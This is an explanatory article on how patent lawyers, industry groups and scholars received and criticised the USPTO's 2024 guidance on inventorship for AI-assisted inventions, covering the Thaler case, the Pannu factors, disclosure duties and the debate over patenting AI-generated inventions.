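# Reception and criticism of Kathi Vidal's AI inventorship guidance

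## What the February 2024 guidance required

In February 2024 the United States Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) told its examiners how to decide who counts as the inventor when artificial intelligence (AI) helped to make an invention. The agency's director, Kathi Vidal, signed the document, *Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2024), or "the 2024 guidance". Its central rule required a human being to have made a "significant contribution" to everything the patent claimed. Industry bodies, patent lawyers, public-interest groups and scholars argued over that rule, and the debate continued after the agency withdrew it in November 2025.

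### Patents, claims and inventors

A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using, selling or importing an invention for a limited time, in exchange for a full public description of it. Most US patents last until 20 years after the filing date, according to the USPTO's *Patents Toolkit*. The patent's claims, which are numbered sentences, define the scope of the invention and the parts of it that the law protects, as Pathak explains in *Basics of claim drafting for utility patent applications*. One patent can contain many claims, some broad and some narrow.

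An inventor is a person who conceives an invention or contributes to its creation, alone or with others. Someone who only supplies the money is not an inventor. The patent right belongs first to the inventors, who usually sign it over to an employer, so the list of inventors determines who had rights to transfer. An incorrect list can also invalidate the patent.

Fortress Iron, a seller of railings, lost two patents in April 2026 because it could not add a missing inventor. The patents covered a cable railing panel and named the company's owner and one employee as inventors. Two employees of a Chinese quality-control firm had suggested changes to fix a fault in the cables, and the final design used those changes. Their contribution came to light when Fortress sued a competitor. Fortress traced one of the two men and added his name, but the other had left his job in 2016 without leaving contact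 details, and a court may correct a patent only after notice to everyone concerned. Judge Lourie (2026) held both patents invalid in *Fortress Iron, LP v. Digger Specialties, Inc*, writing for the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears patent cases from the whole country.

### Thaler's machine

Stephen Thaler, a technologist, raised the question of whether a patent could name a machine as its inventor. In July 2019 he filed two patent applications that listed his AI system, DABUS, as the sole inventor. The law firm Jones Day's *Federal Circuit Affirms Patent Inventors Must Be Human, Not AI* (2022) describes the inventions as a drinks container and a beacon that flashes in a novel, attention-getting pattern. In place of an inventor's last name, Thaler wrote that artificial intelligence had generated the invention. He submitted the inventor's sworn statement on DABUS's behalf, along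 with a document that purported to transfer DABUS's rights to himself.

The USPTO refused the applications, a district court upheld the refusal, and in August 2022 the Federal Circuit agreed. In *Thaler v. Vidal*, Judge Stark (2022) based the decision on the Patent Act's definition of an inventor as an "individual". The Supreme Court reads that word in a statute to mean a human being unless Congress has indicated otherwise, and Stark found no such indication. The act refers to an inventor as "himself or herself" and never as "itself". Thaler also argued that patents on machine-made inventions would encourage innovation, but Stark dismissed this as speculative and without a basis in the text.

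The decision was narrower than it looks because Thaler had insisted that he contributed nothing to the conception of either invention, and the USPTO did not contest this. The court therefore considered only inventions without a human inventor, and Stark expressly left open whether people who invent with the help of AI can get patents.

President Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023 gave the USPTO's director 120 days to publish guidance, with worked examples, on inventorship and the use of AI. The agency had been collecting public views since 2019, and it published the guidance two weeks before the deadline.

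### Conception and the Pannu factors

US patent law divides the making of an invention into conception and reduction to practice. Conception means that the inventor has formed a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention. Reduction to practice means building or carrying out what someone has conceived. Filing a patent application also counts as "constructive" reduction to practice under *2138 Pre-AIA 35 U.S.C. 102(g)* (2024), a section of the USPTO's manual for examiners.

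A person must contribute to the conception of an invention to be an inventor. A machinist who only builds another person's design is not an inventor, however skilled the work. The USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), which replaced Vidal's document, explains that courts consider conception complete when the inventor has a particular solution in mind, clear enough that a person of ordinary skill could build it without extensive research. A general goal or research plan is not enough.

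In unpredictable fields, conception and reduction to practice can happen at the same time, because nobody knows what the invention is until an experiment succeeds. The USPTO cited a case in which an inventor's hope that genetically altered yeast would produce particles of a certain size did not count as conception, because the inventor had no reasonable expectation that it would.

When several people work on an invention, courts also need a way to tell co-inventors from helpers. The usual test comes from a dispute about a plastic lens for the eye. Jaswant Pannu, a doctor, had designed a lens with looped ends that did not snag on tissue. William Link, the president of a lens manufacturer, suggested making it from a single piece of plastic. Pannu then obtained a patent that claimed a one-piece lens and named himself alone. Judge Lourie (1998), in *Pannu v. Iolab Corp*, held that a jury could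 find Link to be a co-inventor, and he listed what a joint inventor must do:

1. contribute significantly to the conception or reduction to practice of the invention;
2. make a contribution that is not insignificant in quality, set against the invention as a whole;
3. do more than explain well-known concepts or the current state of the art to the real inventors.

These are the Pannu factors, and a person who fails any one of them is not an inventor. The first factor mentions reduction to practice, but the USPTO took this to cover only fields in which a successful experiment completes the conception, so building someone else's idea still does not make a person an inventor.

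### One person and an AI system

The Pannu test presupposes a group of people, since its third factor makes little sense for a person working alone, who has no "real inventors" to explain things to. The 2024 guidance nevertheless applied the test to a single person working with an AI system, and later criticism focuses on this step. The USPTO acknowledged that the factors generally apply to two or more people, then wrote that "it follows" that one person who uses AI to create an invention must satisfy them too. The passage cites no decision in which a court had applied the test to a lone inventor. In a summary for clients, the law firm WilmerHale described the guidance as "applying the standard for joint inventorship" to a person who uses AI.

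In her USPTO blog post, *AI and inventorship guidance* (2024), Vidal explained that examiners would ask only whether the named human had done enough, not whether the AI system's work would have made a human an inventor. She did not think she was treating the machine as a partner. She is right about the formal question, but the second Pannu factor weighs a person's contribution against the full invention, and the more the AI system supplied, the less is left to credit to the person. It is hard to see how an examiner could do that weighing without looking at what the machine did.

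Read literally, the 2024 guidance could loosen the law as well as tighten it. A sole inventor ordinarily must have conceived the whole claimed invention, but the guidance required only a significant contribution from a person working alone with AI.

### The rule for each claim

The guidance required at least one person to have contributed significantly to each claim in a patent application. If several people had worked together, each had to have contributed significantly to at least one claim. Someone who had worked alone with an AI system therefore had to have contributed significantly to every claim. If the AI system had produced the substance of one of ten claims unaided, that claim was improper even if the applicant had invented the other nine.

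The applicant also could not fix a claim with no human inventor by correcting the list of inventors. Fortress Iron lost its patents because it could not find a human inventor who had been left off them, and in this case there would be no human to add. The USPTO therefore required the applicant to cancel or amend the claim.

Examiners were to presume that the people named on an application were its true inventors, and to question this only if the file or outside evidence gave them a reason. Vidal expected such cases to be rare, and she added no general requirement to disclose the use of AI. The guidance applied to patents already granted as well as new applications, including those for designs and plant varieties.

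The USPTO conceded that there was no bright line between a significant contribution and an insignificant one. It offered five principles to help, most of them drawn from older cases about human collaborators:

1. **Using AI does not disqualify anyone.** A person who contributes significantly to an AI-assisted invention can be its inventor.
2. **Recognising a problem, or having a general goal or research plan, is not conception.** Someone who merely presents a problem to an AI system may therefore not be an inventor of what comes out. The way a person constructs a prompt to draw out a particular solution could, however, amount to a significant contribution. The case behind this principle concerned a dog harness: one man saw the need to connect its cord to the dog's toes, but another person thought of how to do it, and the first man could not claim to be the sole inventor.
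3. **Reduction to practice alone is not enough.** Nor, necessarily, is recognising that an AI system's output is an invention, particularly when its use would be apparent to anyone of ordinary skill in the field. A person who adds something significant to the output may qualify, and so in some situations may a person who conducts a successful experiment with it.
4. **Developing an essential building block of the invention can count**, even if the person took no part in some of the later work. Someone who designs, builds or trains an AI system to elicit a solution to a specific problem could qualify this way. The precedent was a cancer treatment whose joint inventors included two scientists who had not conceived the treatment but had discovered the protein interaction behind it.
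5. **Control of an AI system does not by itself make anyone an inventor.** A person who owns or oversees the system must still contribute significantly to the conception.

The second and third principles matter most because they cover what people do when prompting a chatbot and using its output. Both repeatedly use "may" and "could".

### The transaxle example

The agency published two worked examples with the guidance, one about a cancer drug and the other about a transaxle, the part of a model car that combines the gearbox with the axle. *Inventorship guidance for AI-assisted inventions*, a set of USPTO slides by Kim, Kumar and Sked (2024), covers three versions of the transaxle example.

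In a hypothetical example, Ruth and Morgan, two engineers at a toy company, ask an AI system called Puerto5 for an original transaxle design for a model car, with a schematic and a description. Puerto5 returns a design with a casing that splits along a vertical plane, a removable transmission fastened inside it, and axle shafts that extend from the casing. The engineers review the design and agree that it should work. The company's first claim covers that design, but neither engineer is its inventor. They recognised that they needed a transaxle, but their prompt only restated that need, and approving the result added nothing to its conception. Puerto5 cannot be an inventor either, so the claim has no inventor.

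Morgan next builds the transaxle, following the schematic exactly and making the casing from steel, a common material in the industry. A second claim, which covers the same transaxle with a steel casing, also fails. Building the design is mere reduction to practice, and Kim and colleagues judged the choice of a well-known material insignificant compared with the invention as a whole.

In the last version, the engineers ask Puerto5 for alternatives, and it suggests a casing that splits along a horizontal plane. They experiment with this and arrive at a different design, with an elongated casing that separates in its upper third and a transmission mounted in the lower two thirds. Morgan also designs a clip fastener to hold the transmission. Both engineers are now inventors because they meet all three Pannu factors. They took the general idea from Puerto5, but the specific arrangement and the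 clip are their own work and integral to the claim.

These outcomes are fairly easy to accept, partly because the facts of the three versions differ so much. The second principle allows a sufficiently detailed prompt to count as a contribution in its own right, but none of the versions includes one. An engineer who specified the horizontal split and the position of the transmission, and left the rest to Puerto5, would find little guidance in them.

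### Vidal's reason, and the status of the guidance

In the announcement by the USPTO (2024), Vidal presented the rule as a balance, saying that patents should promote human ingenuity and investment in AI-assisted inventions while "not unnecessarily locking up innovation for future developments". On this reasoning, the public accepts that for years nobody else may use an invention freely, in order to induce people to invent. The USPTO cited a 2023 copyright ruling, in another of Thaler's cases, for the point that non-human actors need no such inducement.

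That explains why ingenuity should earn a patent, but the role of investment is less clear. Vidal said the patent system exists to protect both, yet under the fifth principle, spending heavily on an AI system gave a company no claim to inventorship.

The 2024 guidance did not have the force of law. It set out how the USPTO read the Patent Act and the court decisions, and it created no rights that anyone could enforce against the agency. An examiner who found no human inventor behind a claim had to reject it under the statute itself, and the applicant could appeal the rejection to the agency's appeal board and to the courts. The agency described the guidance as part of an "iterative process", said it might revise it, and invited public comment by 13 May 2024.

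## Support and objections in the public comments of 2024

The USPTO received 66 separate written comments on the 2024 guidance. The comment period ended on 20 June, according to the USPTO's *New FAQs available on Inventorship Guidance for AI-assisted Inventions*, five weeks after the original deadline. The main associations of patent lawyers, corporate patent owners and university licensing staff supported the guidance. Commenters disagreed more sharply about whether applicants should have to disclose their use of AI to the agency, and about how much a person must do with an AI system to count as the inventor of its output.

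### Who supported the rule, and why

The American Intellectual Property Law Association (AIPLA, 2024) endorsed the USPTO's focus on what people did rather than what the AI system did. It also agreed that a human must contribute significantly to each claim, and asked the agency only to clarify one piece of wording.

AIPLA had told the USPTO in 2023 that AI could not contribute enough to rank as a joint inventor, even if the law treated it as a person, because humans still made the core inventive decisions. If that is right, people who use AI will nearly always qualify as inventors under the rule. FICPI, an international federation of patent attorneys, took the opposite view, that AI was becoming creative enough to produce patentable contributions when a person had merely given it a problem. The USPTO cited both views in the guidance but did not say which was right.

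The Intellectual Property Owners Association (IPO), in its *Comments in Response to Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2024), supported the rule for each claim on behalf of 175 companies and close to 12,000 individuals. Its members wanted to use AI tools in good faith without later losing their patents, and they did not want a separate standard for one kind of technology. IPO thought the guidance met both aims by maintaining "the status quo". That reading is generous, because the rule extended the Pannu factors to people working alone, and IPO itself objected to part of the third principle.

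AUTM (2024), which represents the people who license universities' inventions to companies, urged the USPTO to implement the guidance and monitor how it worked in practice. It also suggested ways to make the text clearer.

The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, or BIO (2024), was more guarded. Its members had not agreed on a view of the guidance, but many expected it to produce "generally the right outcomes for now" because biotech researchers still did so much of the work themselves that they would usually pass the USPTO's legal test. These members did not necessarily think the test was the best one.

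BIO doubted that the law of joint inventorship suited AI-assisted inventions. Courts developed that law to divide rights among people, for example by deciding which collaborators should share a patent. If one person's contribution fell short, someone else still owned the invention. The guidance used the same law to decide whether anyone could own an invention when there was "no one else to join".

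BIO also compared the guidance with foreign law. Germany's Federal Patent Court had refused Thaler's application when it named only DABUS as inventor, but accepted a version that named him. The court considered the way an invention came about irrelevant to its patentability. The UK Supreme Court remarked in 2023 that Thaler's case might well have ended differently if he had claimed to be the inventor and described DABUS as a sophisticated tool. That remark is weaker support than the German ruling because the court did not have to decide the question. Still, BIO had identified a real risk that an invention could be patentable abroad but not in the United States. It did not think American inventors were avoiding AI yet, but it feared that companies would become more cautious over time.

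### What applicants had to disclose

Instead of adding a duty to report the use of AI, the guidance explained how three existing regulations applied to inventorship.

The duty of disclosure in 37 CFR 1.56 requires inventors, their lawyers and anyone else substantively involved in an application to tell the USPTO what they know that is material to patentability. This includes facts that would on their face make a claim unpatentable and facts that contradict the applicant's own arguments. Because an examiner can reject a claim for improper inventorship, the duty extends to evidence that an AI system made the contribution credited to a named inventor. The USPTO said that applicants "rarely need to submit information regarding inventorship" and that it expected no major effect on what they disclosed.

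Under the duty of reasonable inquiry, anyone who submits a paper to the USPTO certifies that they have checked its factual and legal basis as far as the circumstances require. The agency suggested that patent lawyers ask their clients whether and how they had used AI. A lawyer who ignored a clear reason to ask could put the patent at risk and face sanctions. Applicants also had to keep checking inventorship as they amended their claims, because an amendment can remove the part that a person contributed.

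Under 37 CFR 1.105, an examiner may demand information that is reasonably necessary to examine an application, even if it is not material to patentability. To demand information about inventorship, the examiner needed "a reasonable basis to conclude" that a named inventor "may not have contributed significantly". The USPTO described the threshold under this regulation as substantially lower than the one for the duty of disclosure.

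Some readers thought the guidance was stricter than it was. The National Law Review's *AI-Assisted Inventions* said the USPTO was "rethinking" the duty of disclosure, although the guidance stated that the agency was not changing it.

### Whether the existing duties were enough

IPO and AIPLA opposed any further disclosure rule. IPO saw no basis for one because examiners could already reject claims for improper inventorship and applicants already owed the agency a duty of candour.

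BIO objected in particular to any blanket requirement to disclose prompts, training data or details of the AI system. It argued that training data would soon be out of date, and that the same prompt could produce different results on another system, or even on the same one. Readers of a patent also need to know how to make the invention, which they can learn without retracing the inventor's steps. These are good reasons not to demand prompts as part of the instructions for making a drug. They are less convincing on inventorship, because a prompt records what the person contributed even if nobody can reproduce the answer.

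Small software developers worried about cost. ACT | The App Association's *Comments of ACT* (2024) described members who often apply for patents without a lawyer, and called additional disclosures "a barrier to small innovators". ACT noted that almost all technology development involves some automated tool, and asked what the public would gain from an explanation of how an inventor used a spreadsheet. The guidance did not require such an explanation, because it concerned evidence that a named inventor had not made the invention, and using a spreadsheet is not such evidence.

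University licensing staff took a middle position. In a July 2024 letter to the USPTO on the related question of how AI affects prior art, AUTM (2024) favoured disclosing the use of an AI tool when that use was material to patentability. It wanted less detail if the tool had only checked spelling or suggested a general direction to the inventors.

The weak point in IPO's argument is that the duty of disclosure depends on the applicant's own judgement. An engineer who honestly believes that her prompt was a significant contribution will see nothing to disclose, and the USPTO had admitted that there was no bright-line test for deciding whether it was. The duty applies most clearly to people who know they are not inventors, who are also the least likely to comply.

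### CCIA's two questions

CCIA, the trade body for computer, internet and telecommunications companies, feared that many applications would name inventors who had done little or nothing. Its *Comments of The Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) praised the guidance but proposed adding two questions to the form that accompanies every application. The first was "Was AI assistance material to the conception of any patented claims?" Applicants who answered yes would then state whether a human inventor had materially contributed to each of those claims.

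CCIA expected the answers to help both sides in later lawsuits. An honest applicant would have a record of human involvement from the start. If an applicant lied, a competitor could use the false answer to argue inequitable conduct, a defence under which a court refuses to enforce a patent because the applicant deceived the USPTO.

The first question would be more useful. Hardly anyone would answer no to the second, since that would concede that a claim had no inventor. An applicant can answer yes to the first without harm, and that answer would give the examiner a reason to ask more. But applicants would still have to judge what was "material to the conception", so two who had used AI in the same way could answer differently.

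CCIA borrowed its other proposals from the steps the USPTO took against trademark fraud after trademark applications rose by more than 40% in 2021. It suggested random audits of patents, discipline for lawyers who knowingly submit false claims, and a ban on future applications by anyone who could not show good faith. It also mentioned an investigative task force, but did not think one was necessary yet.

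The comparison with trademarks is limited because inventorship is harder to audit. A trademark owner can prove use with a photograph of the product, but an inventorship audit would have to reconstruct who thought of what. CCIA accepted that penalties mattered less for patents, on the grounds that the fees are higher and applicants must use a registered attorney. The second reason is mistaken, since inventors may file for themselves, as ACT's members often do.

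### Whether examiners could ask

The Public Interest Patent Law Institute (2024), a non-profit that speaks for people outside the patent system, such as patients and farmers, thought examiners would "rarely, if ever" ask about inventorship. It objected to the words "reasonable basis to conclude", arguing that an examiner with a doubt has not yet concluded anything and needs the information to reach a conclusion. It wanted a reasonable question or doubt to be enough for an examiner to ask.

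PIPLI's reading leaves out part of the phrase. The examiner had to conclude only that an inventor "may not have contributed" significantly, and a reasonable basis for that conclusion is close to a reasonable doubt. The change PIPLI wanted would therefore have made little difference.

Its prediction was nevertheless sound because, as CCIA said, "Inventorship is private." An examiner can search earlier publications to see whether an invention is new, but an application ordinarily contains nothing about how the inventor arrived at it. After the comment period, the USPTO confirmed that examiners "typically" do not inquire about inventorship, in answers quoted in Sterne Kessler's *USPTO Publishes FAQs on Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions*. A lower threshold does not help an examiner who has no facts to apply it to, though CCIA's first question would have supplied one.

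PIPLI also proposed applying section 112 of the Patent Act more closely. The section requires an applicant to describe the invention and explain how to make and use it. A vague description might show that the applicant never fully understood the invention, and so never conceived it. PIPLI suggested giving examiners more time, assigning several examiners to one application, or running a pilot programme. Closer examination could catch careless applicants, but a full description is weak evidence of conception if an AI system can write it. ACT expected language models to write such descriptions, and warned of "perpetual patenting machines" that would file seemingly sound applications in bulk.

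### Disclosure and record-keeping in 2026

When the USPTO withdrew the 2024 guidance, it also withdrew its explanation of the disclosure duties, but the regulations themselves still apply. The 2025 guidance sets the same inventorship standard whether or not an inventor used AI, which makes it harder to justify a special question about AI on the application form.

Lawyers still debate what the general duty covers. Akopyan (2026), in *Not Every AI Output Belongs in an IDS*, argued that a conversation with an AI system can trigger the duty because of the information it gives the applicant, not because AI was involved. (An IDS is the form on which applicants list such information.) Manatt's *Patent Office Scraps Prior AI-Assisted Inventorship Guidance with New Guidance* advised litigators to prepare for claims that an applicant had withheld AI-generated analyses, or earlier inventions that an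 AI tool had found.

The practical burden has been record-keeping. Morgan Lewis' *USPTO Issues Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) told companies that they still needed to document what people had contributed. Cooley's *USPTO Issues Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2026) gave the same advice to developers of antibody drugs, because AI tools give challengers new ways to attack a patent. Applicants rarely have to send these records to the USPTO, but they may need them years later, when a competitor questions the inventors under oath.

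### When a prompt is enough

PIPLI addressed each of the five guiding principles. It accepted the first, and the part of the second that rules out general research plans, but it was uneasy about the statement that constructing a prompt could be a significant contribution. PIPLI argued that writing a prompt is often the same as stating a problem or making a plan. It asked the USPTO for examples of the prompts and outputs the agency had in mind.

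The guidance referred to a prompt written "to elicit a particular solution", a phrase with two possible meanings. If an engineer already has the solution in mind and uses the AI system to draw it up, she has conceived the invention, and the principle adds nothing to existing law. If the AI system finds the solution and the engineer has only narrowed the search, she has not conceived the whole invention, though she may have contributed to it significantly. The disputed cases are all of the second kind. The transaxle example contains no such prompt, so PIPLI's request was reasonable.

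IEEE-USA, writing on behalf of about 150,000 engineers and allied professionals, wanted the opposite correction. In its *Response to the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office’s Request for Comments* (2024), it argued that "there remains human agency" in prompting an AI system and selecting from its results. It opposed any attempt to measure the degree of human involvement and wanted the USPTO to ask only whether a human had conceived the invention or initiated its reduction to practice. That test would be easy to apply, but almost any prompt would pass it, including the one that failed in the transaxle example.

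### Experiments on an AI system's output

PIPLI agreed with most of the third principle, including that an AI system's rough output can be the start of a person's own conception. It rejected the statement that a successful experiment using the output could in some situations be a significant contribution. PIPLI feared that people would claim an AI system's inventions "merely by observing and understanding them".

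The text did not go that far, because it required the person to conduct a successful experiment. The USPTO relied on the cancer-treatment case for its fourth principle. One of the scientists in that case used an automated search tool to find 292 matching sequences in a database, then ran experiments to learn which kinds of tumour carried a particular protein, which he could not have learned from the search alone.

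A harder case would be a molecule that an AI system designs for a stated purpose and that a chemist then tests by a routine method. If it works, she has learned something nobody knew for certain, but without changing the molecule. The agency's cancer-drug example comes close to this case. The patent-law blog IPKat's *When is the inventor of an AI model also an inventor*, posted in July 2024, describes the example in detail. Marisa, a professor, wants a drug that acts on a protein involved in prostate cancer. Raghu, an AI expert, uses a model that scores compounds from 0 to 1 for how strongly they should bind to the protein. Marisa selects the top six, and she and a postdoctoral researcher test them. The best one also has unwanted effects elsewhere, so they alter its structure.

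Marisa and her colleague are the inventors of the altered compound. The example would have been more useful if the first compound had worked, because then their claim to inventorship would have rested only on selecting and testing it. PIPLI was right that the guidance did not settle this case, although it overstated how much the wording favoured the experimenter.

### Developers who claim their users' inventions

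PIPLI wanted the USPTO to revise or delete the fourth principle, under which the developer of an "essential building block", such as an AI system, could qualify as an inventor. It argued that inventorship depends on how significant a contribution is, and that calling something a building block does not show that it is significant. It warned that people might patent "any and all output" of an AI system because they had chosen its training data. PIPLI agreed with the fifth principle, that controlling an AI system does not make someone an inventor, and wanted it to also cover people who build and train such systems.

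PIPLI added that developers usually deny responsibility for their systems' output when someone sues them over it, and that a legal right to the output might bring legal duties. But inventorship and liability for harm are separate legal questions, so the principle would not have settled liability.

The guidance offers little basis for the fear about training data. A developer could qualify as an inventor only "in some situations", by working "in view of a specific problem", and only if that work was itself a significant contribution to the invention. In another version of the transaxle example, Maverick, the engineer who oversaw the AI system's training, is not an inventor because he knew of no problem with transaxles. Lauren, the data scientist who trained the model that scored Marisa's compounds, is not an inventor either.

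The outcome changes when the developer designs the model with the problem in mind. In a variation on the drug example, Marisa and Raghu build a new model that generates compounds suited to clinical use, with properties such as good absorption and low toxicity. Both are inventors of the drug they select. IPKat saw "a potentially fine line" between designing a system for a specific problem and designing it for a more general one. A company that sells a model for designing antibodies against any protein the customer names would be close to that line.

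IPKat expected the most contention here, over who owns valuable results, and thought any valuable AI-assisted invention would probably have a human inventor. Each joint owner of a US patent can normally use or license it without the others' consent. Jones Day's *Blurring the Line Between the Dry and Wet Lab* (2025) warned that researchers could create joint ownership through an "unwitting" collaboration and lose the exclusivity that makes a patent valuable. A drug company that left out a developer who qualified as an inventor could lose its patents, as Fortress Iron did.

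Contracts can prevent much of this. IPKat noted that the pharmaceutical industry has negotiated rights to the products of shared research platforms for decades, and the guidance allowed inventors to assign their rights to the developer or owner of an AI system. But a contract cannot change who the inventors are, so a customer that has bought every right to a model's output may still need to find out who trained the model, and for what problem, to name the inventors correctly.

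## The objection that inventions made by AI are left unprotected

The argument in 2024 was mostly about how much a person must do to be an inventor. Commenters largely took for granted that an invention no person had conceived would get no patent. Ryan Abbott, a professor of law and health sciences at the University of Surrey and Thaler's lead counsel in *Thaler v. Vidal*, thinks such inventions should be patentable. Abbott (2023) set out his reasons in written testimony to a Senate subcommittee in June 2023, eight months before the guidance appeared. The USPTO declined to adopt his position, and after *Thaler* it could hardly have adopted it without a change in the statute.

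### Abbott's argument

Abbott runs the Artificial Inventor Project, which brings pro bono test cases seeking patents and copyrights for things that AI systems made without a human inventor or author. Its patent cases are Thaler's applications, filed in 18 jurisdictions. By June 2023 South Africa had granted the patents and Saudi Arabia had allowed them. The South African grant carries little weight because, as the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Patent Law* (2026) notes, that country's law does not define "inventor" or require a substantive examination of applications. The European Patent Office's appeal board and appellate courts in Britain, Australia and New Zealand all ruled against Thaler.

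The argument starts from the premise that an AI system, unlike a microscope that helps an inventor to see, may identify the problem, the solution or the use of a solution. A person who did any of these might be an inventor. Abbott compares such a system to a self-driving car, which takes over the driving even though people build it and choose the destination.

He then looks for a human inventor behind the system's output and sometimes finds none. The programmers may have had no idea what problem the system would solve, which makes them like an inventor's teachers, who get no share of the patent. The user may only have asked for an answer. Someone who recognises the value of the output may qualify as an inventor if that takes inventive skill, but not if the value is obvious.

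The 2024 guidance made much the same distinctions between users, developers and people who merely recognise a good result. The USPTO wrote that an AI system "may perform acts that, if performed by a human, could constitute inventorship". So Abbott and the agency agreed that inventions without an inventor can exist, but disagreed about what the law should do with them. The National Law Review's *The USPTO's AI Inventorship Guidance* called such inventions "orphaned".

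Abbott bases his answer on the purposes of patents, which are to encourage people to invent, to publish what they would otherwise keep secret, and to bring inventions to market. These incentives affect an AI system's owner, though not the system itself. In IPWatchdog's interview *Professor Ryan Abbott on Why Patent Law Should Recognize AI Inventors* (2022), he said that giving the patent to the owner would encourage people to make and use inventive machines. This addresses the USPTO's point that non-human actors need no inducement, because the incentive Abbott proposes is meant for the owner.

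Abbott also relies on a sentence in section 103 of the Patent Act, under which the way an invention is made does not affect whether it can be patented. Congress added the sentence in 1952 to abolish a test that reserved patents for a "flash of genius", so that inventions found by slow, mechanical search could be patented too. In Abbott's view, *Thaler* revived that test for machines. This is the weakest step in his argument, because the sentence is in the section on obviousness and the Federal Circuit confined it to that subject. A rule about how people may invent also does not obviously remove the need for a human inventor. However, his proposal does not depend on this point, since he was asking Congress to amend the act.

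### Who would own the patent

Under Abbott's amendment, the application would name the AI system as inventor, and the system's owner would own the patent. He takes the ownership rule from ordinary property law, under which the owner of a cow owns its calf and the owner of a 3D printer owns what it prints. Naming the machine would let the public know how the invention came about and would stop people from taking credit for work they had not done.

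Blaszczyk (2024), in *Impossibility of Artificial Inventors*, wrote that Thaler and Abbott brought their lawsuits "to advance the post humanist cause". That description does not fit the testimony, in which Abbott opposes legal personhood for AI systems and says they have no interests of their own.

The calf rule, under which the owner of an AI system owns what it invents, gives odd results when people use somebody else's system. In the USPTO's transaxle example, Ruth and Morgan got their first design from a free online service. By default, the operator of that service would own the transaxle, rather than the company that wanted it. Abbott answers that owners, programmers and users can agree on something else by contract, which is probably true at least for companies with lawyers.

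He accepted that other arrangements would also be better than no patent. The law could treat the user as the inventor, which is roughly how Germany's Federal Patent Court handled Thaler's case, or let an application name no inventor, as Israel and Austria do. Thaler objected to the German solution, telling R&D World in *When AI does the inventing, the patent system doesn't want to know* that DABUS "is not a prompting system" and that nobody had asked him whether he had prompted it.

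### Ingenuity and the cost of drugs

The USPTO replied with Vidal's rationale that patents reward human ingenuity and that the public should be free to use what came about without it. Whether that policy is a good one depends largely on how much it costs to develop an invention after someone has thought of it. If an AI system returns a workable transaxle in seconds, the toy company will probably build the car anyway, and a patent would mainly keep competitors out.

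Medicines are different because most of their cost comes after the invention, in clinical trials. Abbott, who is also a physician, gives them the most weight. A company that pays for trials wants to know that a rival cannot immediately copy the result. The trials cost the same whether a chemist or a model invented the molecule, but only the chemist's molecule can be patented. Abbott (2023) made this case to scientists in *Allow patents on AI-generated inventions*, published in the journal *Nature*. Baker Botts' *Law professor argues in favor of patent protection for AI-generated inventions* quotes his warning that the present rule "could seriously hamper innovation in biomedicine".

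Members of LML, a centre for law, medicine and life sciences at Cambridge, reached a similar view after reading the guidance. They co-wrote an article predicting a growing class of "inventor-less inventions" that could discourage investment, particularly in drug development.

There is little evidence that anyone has already lost a patent this way. Abbott's main example is Siemens, which was unable to file for several AI-generated inventions because it could not identify a human inventor. He said on a World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) podcast that he learned of the case when the company's chief intellectual property counsel described it at a WIPO meeting. Abbott has also written that patent offices have probably granted patents on such inventions for decades, which would mean that the companies left without protection are mostly those that are candid about AI's role.

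### Secrets and exclusivity in place of patents

Joshua Landau, a lawyer at CCIA, argued in written answers to a House subcommittee that companies have ways other than patents to earn back their investment (Landau, 2024). They can keep an invention as a trade secret or profit from being first to market. Governments can offer prizes, and Congress has created special rights before, for semiconductor designs and boat hulls. Some businesses also thrive on technology they give away, as with open-source software.

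A trade secret is valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep confidential. Secrecy works for things customers never see, such as the temperature settings in a chemical plant or code that runs on a company's own servers, and it can outlast a patent. But it doesn't protect against a competitor who makes the same discovery independently or takes the product apart. The transaxle would stay secret only until the first toy car went on sale. AI makes secrecy less reliable, since a rival with a similar system may get a similar answer. The public also loses, because other engineers can't learn from an invention that is kept secret, and sharing that knowledge is the second purpose on Abbott's list.

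Drugs are among the hardest inventions to keep secret, because the manufacturer has to identify the active ingredient to regulators and on the label, and a chemist can analyse the pill. A company may still be able to hide how it makes a complicated biological drug.

Landau recognised this and proposed a different remedy for medicines, a period of exclusive sales granted by the Food and Drug Administration. A limited version already exists. For five years after approval of a new chemical drug, makers of generics generally cannot rely on the original company's trial data, whether or not there is a patent. Biological drugs get 12 years. A rival may still run its own trials, and the exclusivity does not help a small company that has a promising molecule and needs investors to pay for testing it. But Congress could lengthen the period or strengthen the protection without changing the definition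 of an inventor.

Abbott and Landau are closer on this point than their other disagreements suggest. Landau would have drug companies rely on regulatory exclusivity instead of patents from the start. Abbott expects that they may eventually have to, because AI may make every invention obvious.

### CCIA's reply that the output is obvious

CCIA also argued that AI-generated inventions are too obvious to patent. The law denies a patent to anything that would have been obvious to a person of ordinary skill in the field, and CCIA told the USPTO that whatever lacks a significant human contribution "must be an obvious reconstruction of prior art", meaning earlier public knowledge. Patent Progress, a blog that CCIA runs, argued that AI systems can only rearrange the existing public information they learn from. It added that if any ordinary engineer could get an idea by asking an AI system, the idea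 is within ordinary skill.

The first ground would also count against many human inventions, because people learn from what others have published too, and many good patents cover known parts that nobody had thought to combine. AI systems also learn from private sources. Abbott thought that access to specialised, private data would be the most likely way to make an invention that other systems could not easily reproduce.

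The second ground is better. Landau illustrated it at a House hearing in April 2024 (House Judiciary Committee, *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property*, 2024). He said that if Albert Einstein, he and his six-year-old son could each put a problem to an AI tool and get the same answer, it would be hard to argue that any of them had invented anything.

Abbott agrees with much of this. He wants examiners to judge obviousness by what an average worker with AI would find obvious and, once inventive AI is the normal way of doing research in a field, by what that AI could easily reproduce. Applicants would have to disclose when an AI system had contributed to conception, so that the USPTO could tell which fields had reached that point. CCIA treats AI output as obvious by definition, while Abbott treats it as obvious only when common tools could have produced it. Abbott's version is more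 convincing, because a molecule from one company's model, built on that company's unpublished experiments, may be far from obvious to everyone else.

At the hearing, Representative Kevin Kiley asked why the USPTO needed to look into human contributions at all if the test for obviousness already took AI tools into account. Landau answered that only humans can be inventors under the law. That is correct, but it undercuts the blog's claim, because if AI output were always obvious, the inventorship rule would never be needed to deny it a patent.

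### Whether AI can make inventions

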